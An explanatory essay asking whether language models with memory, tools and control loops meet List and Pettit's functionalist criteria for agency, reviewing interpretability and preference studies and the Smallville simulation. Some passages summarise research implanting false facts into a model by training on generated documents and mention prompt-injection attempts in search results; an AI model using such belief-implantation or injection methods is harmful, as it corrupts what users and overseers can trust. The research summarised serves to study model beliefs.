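# Are AI systems agents in the way companies are? Functionalist criteria of group agency applied to models with memory, tools and control software

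## What makes something an agent on the functionalist theory of groups?

A group agent is an organised collective, such as a company, a court or a state, that can itself believe things, want things and act accordingly. People often describe organisations this way. They say that the International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.5 per cent this year (an example from Kang's *Can Groups Be Agents?*, 2015), or that the US Federal Reserve plans to delay a rise in interest rates. They now speak similarly about software that contains a language model, a program that learned from a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. When such a model has a memory and some tools, its users say that it wants to finish a task or thinks a file has gone missing. Some philosophers hold that such statements about companies are often literally true. If they are right, the statements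 about software may be literally true for the same reasons.

The most developed theory of group agents comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. In *Group agency*, List and Pettit (2011) argue that groups such as companies really are agents, over and above the people in them. They reject two rival theories, which Pauer-Studer (2016) describes in *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency*. On the "animation theory", a group has a life of its own, separate from its members, which List and Pettit find untenable. On the "authorization theory", the members empower a spokesperson, and the group's view is whatever that person says on their behalf. The members would most reasonably do this by majority vote, but majority votes on connected questions can leave a group contradicting itself even when every member is consistent. A group's view also isn't simply the sum of what its members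 think. O'Madagain (2012) points out in *Group Agents* that every member of Cuba's governing party may happen to intend to have coffee with breakfast tomorrow, yet it still sounds wrong to say that Cuba intends to.

List and Pettit first define an agent without mentioning groups, then ask whether a group could be one. Kang considers this the new part of their account, because most earlier defenders of group agency either left "agent" undefined or relied on an intuitive sense of the word. Given such a definition, anyone who denies that groups are agents also has to say what groups lack. Because the definition doesn't mention people, one can also apply it to machines.

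### The three conditions

An agent, for List and Pettit, is a system with three features:

- It has representational states, which "depict how things are in the environment".
- It has motivational states, which "specify how it requires things to be in the environment".
- It can process these states so that it intervenes suitably "whenever that environment fails to match a motivating specification".

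A representational state functions as a belief, and a motivational state as a desire or goal. The two have different purposes, so they differ in what should change when they don't match the world. Someone who believes that an open door is shut should correct the belief, whereas someone who wants the door shut has made no mistake and should change the door instead. List and Pettit treat each state as an attitude paired with an object, so a belief and a desire can have the same object (the door's being shut) and differ only in the attitude.

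The theory's first example of an agent is a simple robot designed to keep certain objects upright on a table. Its receptors continually scan for any glass, cup or bottle lying on its side. When the robot detects one, it rolls over to the object, grasps it and levers it upright, adjusting its movements to the object's size, shape, distance and direction. The robot has representational states because its receptors, and whatever depends on them, register how things are on the table. It has a motivational state because it is organised to bring about a particular condition, that the objects are upright. Its wheels and levers let it act when an object isn't. The definition doesn't require a sentence such as "bottles should stand up" to appear anywhere inside the machine. It also doesn't require the robot to succeed every time, since a bottle may roll off the table before the robot reaches it.

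Ten years later, List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) restated the conditions in terms closer to ordinary psychology. An agent has states that encode its beliefs about how things are, states that encode its desires or goals for how things should be, and the ability to interact with its environment in pursuit of those goals and in line with those beliefs. List's example is a man who believes that there is tea in the kitchen, wants to drink tea, and so goes to the kitchen. His belief and desire explain the walk and also make it reasonable, which is a stronger requirement than causing it. (List and Pettit have separate standards of rationality, which require an agent's attitudes to fit the facts and one another.) List hedges slightly by writing that an agent meets "at least" these three conditions, whereas Pauer-Studer reads List and Pettit's book as making them necessary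 and jointly sufficient, so that every agent meets them and anything that meets them is an agent.

The three conditions leave out much that people associate with minds. List mentions emotions, hopes, fears, subconscious states and the ability of adult humans to reason about what they ought to do, but requires none of them. Consciousness is not required either. A company may well have no single stream of experience, and O'Madagain compares it in this respect to the philosopher's zombie, an imaginary being that behaves like a person but feels nothing. This possibility bears on whether a company is a person, but it does not prevent the company from meeting the three conditions. List also treats moral agency as a separate, more demanding status that an agent may or may not reach, so calling a system an agent in this sense does not imply that it can be blamed for anything.

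Pauer-Studer thinks the definition still leaves out too much. She does not dispute that beliefs and desires cause actions, but she thinks this causal account omits what makes something an agent. She argues that agents ask themselves whether they have good reason to act on a desire. The robot, in her view, is not an agent in the full sense, and we speak metaphorically when we credit it with beliefs and desires. Its program determines how it turns its states into movements, and if the program fails, there is no robot left to choose another one. A group agent, by contrast, has to decide how it will reach its decisions, based on what kind of organisation it is and which principles it holds.

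Dai (2024) draws a similar distinction in *Beyond Personhood*, which applies political theory to AI research. Dai calls List and Pettit's view "mechanistic" because it makes agency depend on what a system can do with the information it has. She contrasts it with a "volitional" view, taken mainly from the philosopher Charles Taylor, on which an agent actively decides in accordance with its own desires. AI systems can be agents on the mechanistic view but not on the volitional one.

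This disagreement is partly about the word "agent". List could accept that the table robot never reflects on its goals and still call it an agent, because he has the further category of moral agents for those that do reflect. It would be harder for him to accept the objection that the robot has beliefs and desires only in a metaphorical sense. Whether that objection is right depends on what a belief is, but if it is right, it also applies to more complex machines whose states work in the same way.

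### What functionalism allows

Functionalism is the view that a state is a belief or a desire because of its role in the system that has it, which includes what causes it, how it combines with other states, and what behaviour follows. The material matters only because it enables the state to play that role. A pendulum clock and a quartz clock, for example, are both clocks because they keep time. Similarly, a functionalist does not need to find neurons in something before attributing a belief to it. Philosophers call a property "multiply realisable" when different materials or arrangements can give rise to it.

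O'Madagain uses dots on a page to explain supervenience, as List and Pettit apply it to groups. Facts about a whole supervene on facts about its parts when the whole cannot differ without some difference in the parts. The dots determine what shape they form, but the shape is not identical with those particular dots, because an entirely different collection could form the same one. On List and Pettit's account, the attitudes of a group supervene on the contributions of its members. Other members could have produced the same group attitude, and so could the same members with a different pattern of opinions, depending on how the group is organised.

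According to List, agency therefore comes with at least three kinds of hardware: biological in humans and other animals, electronic in robots and other AI systems, and social in group agents. He expects the boundaries to blur as technology alters human bodies and organisations. He also concludes that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence in which the hardware is social. Here he builds on Rohit Parikh's phrase "social software", which covers voting systems, procedures and institutions in so far as they carry out computations through people. A firm might register its position in sales reports and stock counts, set its aims in a budget passed by the board, and act through staff who place orders and sign contracts. The firm can respond to a fall in sales even if no single employee has all the relevant information.

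List's work on AI returns to the kind of case the theory began with, the robot in the 2011 book. But his examples in 2021 were driverless cars, drones, trading programs and medical robots, and he allowed that weaker systems may be better described as advanced tools. He also said little about internal structure. He observed that groups and AI systems each combine inputs from different sources, must meet standards of rationality as a whole, and must revise their beliefs as new information arrives. He left these points for others because his subject was responsibility, particularly for harms for which no individual human seems to bear enough of the blame. For software with several distinct components, the structural questions need to be answered before the questions about responsibility.

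### Why think that group agents are real?

A definition tells us what a group agent would be. It does not show that there are any. Kang reads List and Pettit as defending only the logical possibility of group agents, without claiming of any actual group that it is one. (Kang goes on to argue that they fail even at this, because of difficulties over how members' attitudes combine into those of the group.) List's later paper has a more direct argument, which runs from the practice of social science to the reality of some group agents:

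1. We cannot make sense of the behaviour of certain organised collectives unless we ascribe intentional agency to them.
2. If we need to ascribe a property to something in order to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional justification for assuming that it really has the property.
3. So we have a provisional justification for assuming that these collectives really are intentional agents.

The evidence for the premise about collectives comes from economics and political science. Economists apply the same models of rational choice to firms as to people, and List remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit the textbook model of a self-interested maximiser better than any human does. Scholars of international relations often model the Cold War as a strategic game between the United States and the Soviet Union. The premise about explanation rests on the general view that we should consult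 our best scientific theories of a domain to learn what exists in it. We believe in gravity and electromagnetic fields, for example, because physicists need them to explain what they observe. This justification is provisional, because a theory can turn out to be wrong or we may have some special reason to distrust it.

An opponent will dispute the word "indispensable". "Microsoft intends to increase profits" could be shorthand for a statement about its managers, board members or shareholders. If social scientists could always replace the shorthand with such a statement and lose nothing, they would not need to treat Microsoft as an agent. Kang reports a similar objection from the philosopher Kurt Sylvan, who contends that a group's beliefs reduce to neat patterns in what its members accept. List and Pettit reply that a group can arrive at a belief in many different ways, and that its members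 accept the belief only after the group has formed it. If they are right about the order, a survey of what the members accept would show what the group believes but would not explain how it came to believe it. The reply is persuasive for a body with a formal procedure, such as a court whose judges must abide by a ruling once the court has issued it. It has less force for a small firm whose owner decides everything, because a description of the owner might serve just as well.

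The argument covers only collectives whose behaviour we can explain better by treating them as agents. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are not a group agent, because anyone who knows where each of them is heading gains nothing by supposing that the crowd has a destination. Workers on strike coordinate, may share an intention, and together produce an effect that none of them could produce alone. List nevertheless excludes them, along with villagers who cooperate to provide a public good, because the agents in such cases are still the individuals. Joint action can be part of group agency, and organised collectives often rely on it, but it does not create a further agent by itself. The trade union that called the strike may well be an agent, and List and Pettit include trade unions among their examples. A union has standing procedures through which it forms a view and holds to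 it while members come and go. It can still be an agent when its members quarrel, so long as an observer needs to treat it as one to explain what it does.

On this argument, showing that a software system is an agent takes an explanation of its behaviour that fails once goals and beliefs are removed. The label is not enough, since machine learning researchers routinely call their systems "agents" but, as Dai notes, the word is often shorthand for what a program does and carries no theory with it. Suppose a system finds a file locked, tries a second copy, finds that locked too, and writes to the owner for permission. A full record of the computer's arithmetic would account for every character the system produced. But someone who wanted to predict what it would do about a third locked copy would do better to suppose that it was trying to read the file.

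List, who calls himself a realist, holds that a system is an agent because it meets the three conditions, and that our ability to interpret it as an agent is good evidence that it meets them. Interpretivists, among whom he places Daniel Dennett, hold that being an agent just means being something whose behaviour we can usefully predict by treating it as one, so there is no further fact to find evidence for.

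A realist therefore has to look inside, and ask which components of a system could hold the states and carry out the actions.

### The parts of a composite system

The bare model is the central component, a trained language model without added memory, tools or control software. It consists mainly of weights, commonly many billions of numbers that were adjusted during training until the model became good at continuing text. The weights stay fixed while people use the model, and they store whatever it has retained from its training about chemistry or French grammar. Developers usually follow the first long round of training (pretraining) with a shorter one (fine-tuning), which changes the weights further and shapes how the model responds, for instance by making it follow instructions and decline certain requests.

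The model runs incoming text through its weights to produce a second set of numbers, the activations, which are specific to that text and used only for the current computation. It uses the activations to calculate which fragment of a word is likely to come next. The computer picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The context window is the limit on how much text the model can take into account at once. The term also refers to the text currently in the window, which includes the instructions, the conversation so far and any pasted documents. Text outside the window doesn't affect the reply unless it was in the training data. The bare model keeps no record of the exchange after the reply. A chat program appears to remember the previous question because it sends the whole conversation again with each new message.

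Sending the conversation again is a simple example of what a scaffold does. The scaffold is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly, assembles the input for each call and acts on the output. It often has a memory store outside the model, such as a folder of notes or a database. The scaffold saves text there, and later searches the store and copies what seems relevant back into the context window. It also connects the model to tools, such as a search engine, a mailbox or a program that runs code. The model outputs only text, so it cannot operate these tools by itself. It can write a line in an agreed format that names a tool and gives the input for it. The scaffold recognises the line, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input.

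A loop joins the model, scaffold, memory store and tools into a composite system. Suppose a shop owner instructs such a system to check every morning whether a delivery has come, and to write to the supplier if it has not. The scaffold calls the model with the instruction, yesterday's notes and a list of the available tools. The model produces a request to search the stock records. The scaffold runs the search, finds no delivery, adds that finding to the context window and calls the model again. The model now produces an email to the supplier, which the scaffold sends. On a further call the model writes a short note that the supplier has been reminded, the scaffold files the note in the memory store, and the loop stops until the next day. By then the activations are gone and the weights have not changed, so the system relies on the scaffold retrieving the note to avoid sending the same email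 again.

Dai tries to match some of these parts to List and Pettit's conditions. For a capable language model, she counts the weights and activations as representational states, and the user's prompt together with the fine-tuning as the motivational state. The model exercises its capacity to act by producing text. Her other case is close to List and Pettit's robot. Researchers used a model that handles both images and text to steer a robot arm on tasks such as "move the bowl to the sink". The weights, the activations and the current camera image represent the scene, the task sets the goal, and the arm picks up the bowl. Everything she counts in the first case belongs to the model or to the text that enters and leaves it, while the second case also includes an arm that is not part of the model.

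## Does a language model on its own meet the three conditions?

On Dai's mapping, a language model on its own meets all three conditions. But she gives the mapping only a few sentences, and each part is open to doubt. The weights might be a store from which the model can produce many conflicting claims, rather than a set of beliefs. The prompt might be one more thing the model registers, rather than something it wants. And the model produces text whether or not anyone reads it, so it isn't obvious that producing text counts as intervening in anything.

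### Do the weights and activations represent how things are?

The weights don't change after training, so they cannot register that a bottle has just fallen over. They could still be beliefs, however. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is in France. Philosophers call such a belief dispositional, because it consists in being ready to answer, plan and infer as if Paris were in France. If the weights make a model ready to do the same, they may amount to dispositional beliefs, while the activations register what the current text contains.

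A more serious worry is that the same weights can produce incompatible accounts, such as an astronomer's account of the planets for one user and an astrologer's for another. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) considers this objection to treating AI systems as agents. A language model may give inconsistent answers to different users or prompts, so its outputs may not reflect any stable internal state that plays the role of a belief. It may be only a "stochastic parrot", the phrase that Bender and colleagues made famous in 2021 for a system that puts words together by their statistical patterns. On that view, the output fits the input because training favoured a good fit, and no state inside the model is about planets.

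List replies, drawing on the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, that a model trained only to predict text may do this well by having accurate beliefs. People also form accurate beliefs because these help them do other things, such as invest money or get from Prague to Toronto. A model that has to continue thousands of texts about journeys might likewise do better with some internal map. List quotes Levinstein and Herrmann's view that whether AI systems have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter". As evidence, he cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who reported in 2023 that individual units inside language models reliably encode coordinates in space and time.

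This reply shows that "it has no beliefs" doesn't follow from "it was only trained to predict". It doesn't show that any model has beliefs, and functionalists disagree about what would show that. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which discusses language models equipped with a memory, contrasts two versions of functionalism. On the first, only a system's behavioural and cognitive dispositions matter, and such models can have beliefs and desires. On the second, psychofunctionalism, the relevant roles come from scientific psychology, and the models may lack beliefs because their internal constitution differs so much from ours. Consistent answers might therefore convince the first kind of functionalist but not the second, so it helps to have experiments that alter or examine the model's internal workings.

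Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. One of the falsehoods was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For some tests they put the falsehood in the prompt, using the most convincing version they could find. For others they altered the weights by training the model further on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the falsehood as true. They also tried editing particular weights directly, which worked poorly. After either the prompt or the training, the model used the false temperature in tasks that didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

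The difference appeared when a second model spent four turns arguing against the falsehood. The prompted model often gave it up, whereas the model with further training usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. The training worked less well for falsehoods that contradict basic knowledge. One model used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when the researchers told it to criticise a text containing it.

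Slocum and colleagues also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to separate true statements from false ones. The probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true, whether they came from the prompt or from training. In a stricter test on a smaller model, the researchers trained probes specifically to detect implanted falsehoods. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones implanted by training.

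The weights seem to be more than a store of sentences. Changing them changed the model's conclusions on distant topics, much as a new belief does in a person. A claim in the prompt worked more like an assumption made for the sake of argument. But resistance to challenge is a doubtful sign of belief, because people can give up a real belief as soon as someone corrects them. Someone who reads the wrong temperature on a packet may believe it until a baker objects. An agent that held on to a falsehood against every good argument would do badly by List and Pettit's standard that attitudes should fit the facts. The bare model has particular trouble meeting this standard because a correction during a conversation does not change its weights.

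*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), which mainly studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives evidence that particular states of a model's activations cause particular outputs. The researchers developed a method of finding patterns in the activations that, on average over a thousand texts, make the model more likely to produce a given word now or later. They told the model to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was strong just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced that pattern with an equal amount of the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

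The researchers repeated this for fourteen categories, and also split the model's representation of each concept into two parts. One part, made up of the patterns their method detects, accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in the representation. Swapping this part put the substitute among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder. Similar states appeared in work that the model didn't write down. When the researchers had it copy a sentence about an old painting while working out 3² − 2, it wrote only the sentence, but the patterns for "nine" and then "seven" appeared in successive layers of the network.

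In his account of free will, List says that a mental state controls an action if the action would not happen without the state and would still happen, given the state, in similar circumstances. The swapping experiments come close to testing this directly. Still, thinking of soccer is not a belief, since a belief has content that can be true or false, and the method can detect only concepts that correspond to single words or word fragments. Other readings look more like beliefs. In one case the model's activations marked some suspicious search results as an attempt to slip it instructions, and in another they registered a bug in code it was reading. Both are assessments of how things are, at least in the text the model was given.

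Beliefs should also fit decisions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares the two in screening for kidney disease, in the party game Werewolf (where players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf) and in forecasts of social science experiments. It finds that the probabilities models state are fairly good measures of their beliefs, especially in the more capable models. However, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that model beliefs depend far more on context than those of humans or animals, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) also denies that language models have "unified beliefs or intentions", though it grants that they encode rich internal representations.

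Both sides accept that a language model has internal states that carry information and shape its output, but they dispute whether those states form a single, settled view of the world. List and Pettit's condition on representation doesn't require such a view. Consistency is required only by their separate standards of rationality. A bare model can therefore have representational states even if those states are inconsistent with one another.

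### Does anything in the model set a goal?

A prompt gives a model a goal only if the model tends to act on it, because the same words can report a fact or set an aim, depending on what the system does with them. A model that has had only pretraining may continue "Write a poem about the sea" with another exercise, as if it were completing a worksheet. After fine-tuning, it writes the poem. The prompt therefore specifies the goal, while the tendency to pursue it comes from the fine-tuned weights.

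A goal of this kind lasts no longer than the reply. To find out whether models have more lasting preferences, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 18 open and 5 proprietary models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to pick the one it would prefer by replying only "A" or "B", and the researchers presented each pair in both orders to allow for any bias towards the first option. They then looked for a utility function, an assignment of numbers to outcomes on which a higher number means a more preferred outcome. Their version allows for noise by giving each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is then:

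P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If x and y have the same average utility, the fraction is 0 and the probability is one half. As the gap between their average utilities grows relative to the noise, the choice becomes more predictable. If utilities fitted to some of the choices also predict the rest, the model chooses as though it had a single ranking.

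This worked better in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would form a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but in the largest models the rate was below 1 per cent. Probes could predict the utilities from the models' activations. The rankings partly carried over to open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. On these questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. In 20 invented scenarios, larger models also tended to rate a situation by how likely it was to lead to a good outcome, which is how an agent values a means to an end.

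The ranking has held up in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure on seven of them, with outcomes concerning religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices on average, and 88.9 per cent in the worst case. But the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and behaviour. This matters for the second condition, because a motivational state has to affect what a system does as well as how it ranks options when asked.

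Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that the questionnaires reveal stable preferences. They gave five models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had already answered, then reversed the order of the answer options or had the models reply with a number instead of words. These changes should make no difference, but on a scale from 0 to 1 they often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. In a separate hiring exercise, models rated pairs of cover letters differently when the researchers called them a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

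Khan and colleagues also re-examined the finding in *Utility Engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They had the same model compare lives in eleven countries. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. This isn't an exact repeat of the original test, because they averaged ratings instead of fitting utility curves. They also acknowledge that preferences may be stable in narrower circumstances.

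The neutral answers can be read in two ways. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to say that all lives count equally, in which case the forced choices reveal a ranking it would otherwise deny. Mazeika and colleagues take roughly this view. Or the forced choices may have created the ranking. If a country's name has slightly more favourable associations in the training data, that could tip each choice the same way and produce a neat ranking even if the model has no desires. Either reading would explain the small number of cycles. Evidence that the ranking guides the model when nobody is asking it to rank things would help to decide between them, but that evidence is weaker.

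A model may also have more than one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests a consequence of the idea that a model has a single ranking plus random noise. If such a model chooses tea over coffee 70 per cent of the time and coffee over water 80 per cent of the time, it should choose tea over water at least 80 per cent of the time. A figure of 60 per cent would break this rule without creating a cycle, because tea would still beat water. All the models tested broke the rule significantly on every dataset (p < 0.01), even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed. This is compatible with the low rate of cycles. The rule also assumes that the noise is the same for every outcome, whereas the formula in *Utility Engineering* lets it vary and so can account for some of the failures.

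*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) suggests that the several rankings might correspond to different deployment contexts. In more than 1.2 million choices by five models in five contexts, the broad order of 50 outcomes stayed mostly the same across contexts, but the rates at which models would trade one outcome for another changed by large factors. The paper describes a model's preferences as a "context-indexed family of stances". *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) finds that, among 30 models, some change their choices between short-term and long-term rewards by more than 20 percentage points depending on how the choice is framed, while others hardly change.

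The evidence suggests that a fine-tuned model has something that works as a goal while it produces a reply, and broad leanings that carry over from one context to the next. But it doesn't seem to have settled aims that would let an observer predict what it will pursue before seeing the prompt.

### Is producing text a way of acting?

Suppose someone asks a bare model for a list of ten rivers. After nine rivers the list is too short, so the model adds a tenth and stops. If the text counts as its environment, the model resembles the robot that sets bottles upright, because it detects a mismatch and corrects it. But counting the text as the environment makes the third condition very easy to meet, and it works only for goals about the text itself.

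Most requests to a model concern something else. Without a scaffold, the shop owner's email to the supplier would never go out.

The bare model's problem is less a lack of readers than an inability to follow up on its output. A castaway who throws a message in a bottle into the sea has acted even if nobody finds it. She can watch the bottle float away, remember throwing it, and throw another next week if no ship comes. The bare model can do none of this, and having readers doesn't help it much. A prisoner who can only talk is still an agent, and can change the world by persuading a guard. But the prisoner hears the guard's reply, whereas a model receives a reader's reply only if some program feeds it in.

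Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, cites a similar point from Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, who argued in 2023 that language models lack a tight feedback loop between acting in the world and perceiving the effects, but expected that it might soon close. Ward's own test for agency is whether a system adapts its behaviour robustly, across a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. A chess program may pursue its goal coherently, but only on a chessboard. A language model copes with many more situations, but may change its behaviour because of irrelevant features of the prompt. Agency is one of Ward's conditions for personhood, and he calls the evidence on whether current systems meet those conditions "surprisingly inconclusive".

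### Which condition does the denial rest on?

The bare model meets the first condition, though its representations may not be consistent with one another. It meets the second within a single reply, but only loosely beyond it. It meets the third only for goals about its own text, because it cannot intervene in anything outside the text or find out whether an intervention worked.

People deny that the bare model is an agent for different reasons. *Six misconceptions about large language models* objects to the claim that the model has unified beliefs or intentions, which concerns the first two conditions. This objection is weaker than one based on the third condition, because List and Pettit's definition doesn't require unity and experiments increasingly show that some internal states function at least partly as beliefs. An objection based on the third condition doesn't depend on what experiments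 find inside the model, since even a model with perfectly consistent beliefs and desires couldn't send the email.

The denial can still be disputed. Dai's mapping counts text generation as action, and if that is enough, the bare model is an agent on List and Pettit's definition. A defender of the mapping could add that text changes the world all the time by changing what its readers do. That is true of a model in use, but it depends on a reader and on a program that carries the reader's answers back to the model, so it doesn't show that the model on its own is an agent.

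## What do memory, tools and a control loop add?

A bare model can write a correction to a faulty program, but it can't save the correction or find out whether it works. A composite system can do both. Suppose a library has a program that calculates fines for overdue books, and twelve tests for it. Each test gives the program a due date and a return date and compares the resulting fine with the correct one. One test fails, so the library's programmer instructs a composite system to make all twelve pass without changing the tests.

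### Repairing a program in five turns

The system has one tool that runs the tests, another that displays a file, and a third that replaces one line of a file and then reruns the tests. The scaffold also keeps a notes file, which starts empty, and copies its contents into the context every time it calls the model.

On the first turn, the context contains only the instruction and a description of the tools. The model produces a request to run the tests. The scaffold runs them and adds the result to the context. Eleven tests pass, but for a book due on 28 February 2024 and returned on 1 March, the program charges for one day instead of two.

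On the second turn, the model outputs a note that the leap-year test fails and a request to read the program. The returned text includes a list of month lengths, where line 14 sets February to 28 days.

On the third turn, the model writes that line 14 is the likely cause and calls the editing tool to change 28 to 29. The tool saves the change and runs the tests. The 2024 test now passes, but another fails because the program charges for two days when a book due on 28 February 2023 is returned the next day.

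By the fourth turn, the context window is nearly full (a real program might have thousands of lines). The model writes a longer note, recording that using 29 days on line 14 fixes 2024 but breaks 2023, and that the next step is to use 29 only in leap years. The scaffold saves the note and empties the context.

The fifth turn therefore starts with only the instruction, the tool descriptions and the notes. The model writes a new line 14 that sets February's length to 29 days in leap years and 28 in other years. The tool saves it, and all twelve tests pass. The loop calls the model one last time, the model outputs a message that the work is finished, and the loop stops.

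| Turn | What plays the belief role | What plays the goal role | Intervention in the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's general knowledge of programs | The instruction | None, since running the tests only gathers information |
| 2 | The test result, and the note about it | The instruction | None |
| 3 | The program's text, and the note about line 14 | The instruction | Changing 28 to 29 |
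| 4 | The new test result | The instruction | None, since the system changes only its notes |
| 5 | The note on what 29 days fixed and broke | The instruction, and the next step in the notes | Writing the leap-year rule |

The note from the fourth turn plays both roles. If the first half describes the program wrongly, the system should correct that half, but if the program doesn't yet match the second half, the system should change the program. Both halves are English text in the same file, but the system uses them differently.

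### Taking the parts away

Suppose the scaffold still empties the context after the fourth turn but keeps no notes. The fifth call then begins with only the instruction. The model runs the tests, finds the 2023 test failing, looks at line 14 and may well change 29 back to 28, which restores the original fault. The system could alternate between the two mistakes until someone stopped it. It still represents the program between clearings of the context, so it fails the representation condition only for what it learned before the last one. On a task short enough to fit in one context window, the lack of notes would make no difference.

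Without tools, the model can't see the program unless the programmer pastes it in. It may then find the fault and print the right line, but the file stays as it was, so the model doesn't meet the condition on action. If the system could display files and run tests but not edit, it would keep an accurate record of the fault but couldn't repair it. If it could edit but got no test results, it would change the program without knowing whether the changes worked.

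Without the loop, the scaffold calls the model once, runs whatever tool it names, and stops. The model would probably ask to run the tests, and nothing would read the result. Even if the programmer pasted in the program and the model used its one call to change 28 to 29, the new failure would go unnoticed. The system would also fail the condition on action, even though it had acted, because List and Pettit require an agent to intervene whenever the environment fails to match its goal, not just once.

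Deleting the goal text has a less clear result. A model that saw a failing test would probably still try to repair the program, because fine-tuning has made repair the usual response. Replacing the instruction is more revealing. If the programmer asks only for a comment explaining the fault, the same test results and weights lead to a different edit. The text is therefore working as a goal, although one may still ask whether a goal written by the programmer counts. The motivational condition would fail only if the instruction, the next step in the notes and the tendencies from fine-tuning were all removed, because nothing in the system would then favour twelve passing tests over eleven.

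### Memory and planning in a simulated village

*Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of this kind, which the researchers built and then tested with some parts removed. Its simulated village, Smallville, has 25 characters, all run by the same model, a version of ChatGPT. Each character starts with a paragraph about its job, relationships and interests, which the software splits into the character's first memories. As the character moves around, the software adds what the character observes, such as an empty refrigerator, to a list of dated sentences called the memory stream.

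The stream soon becomes too long for the context window, so the software gives every memory a score and retrieves those with the highest:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for each hour of game time since the software last retrieved the memory, so after a day it is about 0.89. The model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the memory is new. Cleaning a room gets 2, and asking someone out gets 8. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The software calculates it by having the model turn each text into a list of numbers and then comparing the lists. The software rescales all three quantities to run from 0 to 1 and weights them equally (α₁, α₂ and α₃ are all 1).

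With retrieval alone, the characters were poor at drawing conclusions. When an interviewer asked Klaus, a student, whom he would like to spend an hour with, he named Wolfgang because Wolfgang appeared most often in his memories, although the two only ever passed each other in their dormitory. Park and colleagues therefore added a step called reflection. When the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the model receives the latest hundred memories and suggests three questions it could answer from them. The software retrieves memories relevant to each question, and the model draws general conclusions, citing the memories that support them. The software adds these conclusions to the stream. Once the stream recorded that Klaus was devoted to his research and that Maria cared about hers, he chose Maria.

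When the software asked the model only what Klaus should do now, he had lunch at noon, again at half past twelve and again at one. To prevent this, the model plans each character's day in the morning, first in five to eight parts, then by the hour, then in steps of 5 to 15 minutes. The software stores the plan in the memory stream. At every step of the game, it gives the model the character's latest observations and asks whether to continue with the plan or react. If a user sets Isabella's stove on fire while she is making breakfast, she turns off the stove and makes breakfast again.

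To test the parts, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters, asking for instance who was running for mayor, or what they would do if their breakfast were burning. They collected answers from the full software and from three reduced versions. They also paid people to watch a replay of a character's life and answer in its place. A hundred evaluators ranked the answers by how believable they were, which gave these ratings:

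| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full software | 29.89 |
| Without reflection | 26.88 |
| Without reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Paid workers playing the character | 22.95 |
| Without observations, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the workers and the most reduced version. Park and colleagues report a gap of eight standard deviations (d = 8.16) between the full software and the most reduced version. But these standard deviations measure uncertainty about each rating, not how much the evaluators' judgements varied, so the figure exaggerates how different the answers looked.

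The paid workers are certainly agents, yet they scored lower than software with some of its parts missing, so the ratings can't measure agency. The ratings do support part of the removal test, because removing the observations lowered them the most, as one would expect if the observations function as beliefs about the village. But the experiment didn't test the condition on action, because the evaluators compared only answers to questions. It also didn't remove the loop or the ability to act in the village from any version.

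### Do such systems have beliefs and desires?

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini use the Smallville characters as their main example in *AI Wellbeing*. They call such systems "language agents". They work out what each of the main theories of belief and desire implies, without defending any one of them. They suggest that for a language agent, to believe something is to have a sentence in its memory stream that states it, and to desire something is to have a sentence there stating that the agent desires it.

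On representationalism, beliefs and desires are representations inside the agent. The philosopher Jerry Fodor required that these have contents that can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied. They must also cause things, and they must largely obey the generalisations of everyday psychology, for example that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. The sentences in a memory stream have meanings, and they affect what a character does. Fodor argued that thinking takes place in an inner code, a language of thought, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that for language agents this language is English. (Anyone can open the file and read the agent's goals, which some people regard as a safety advantage.)

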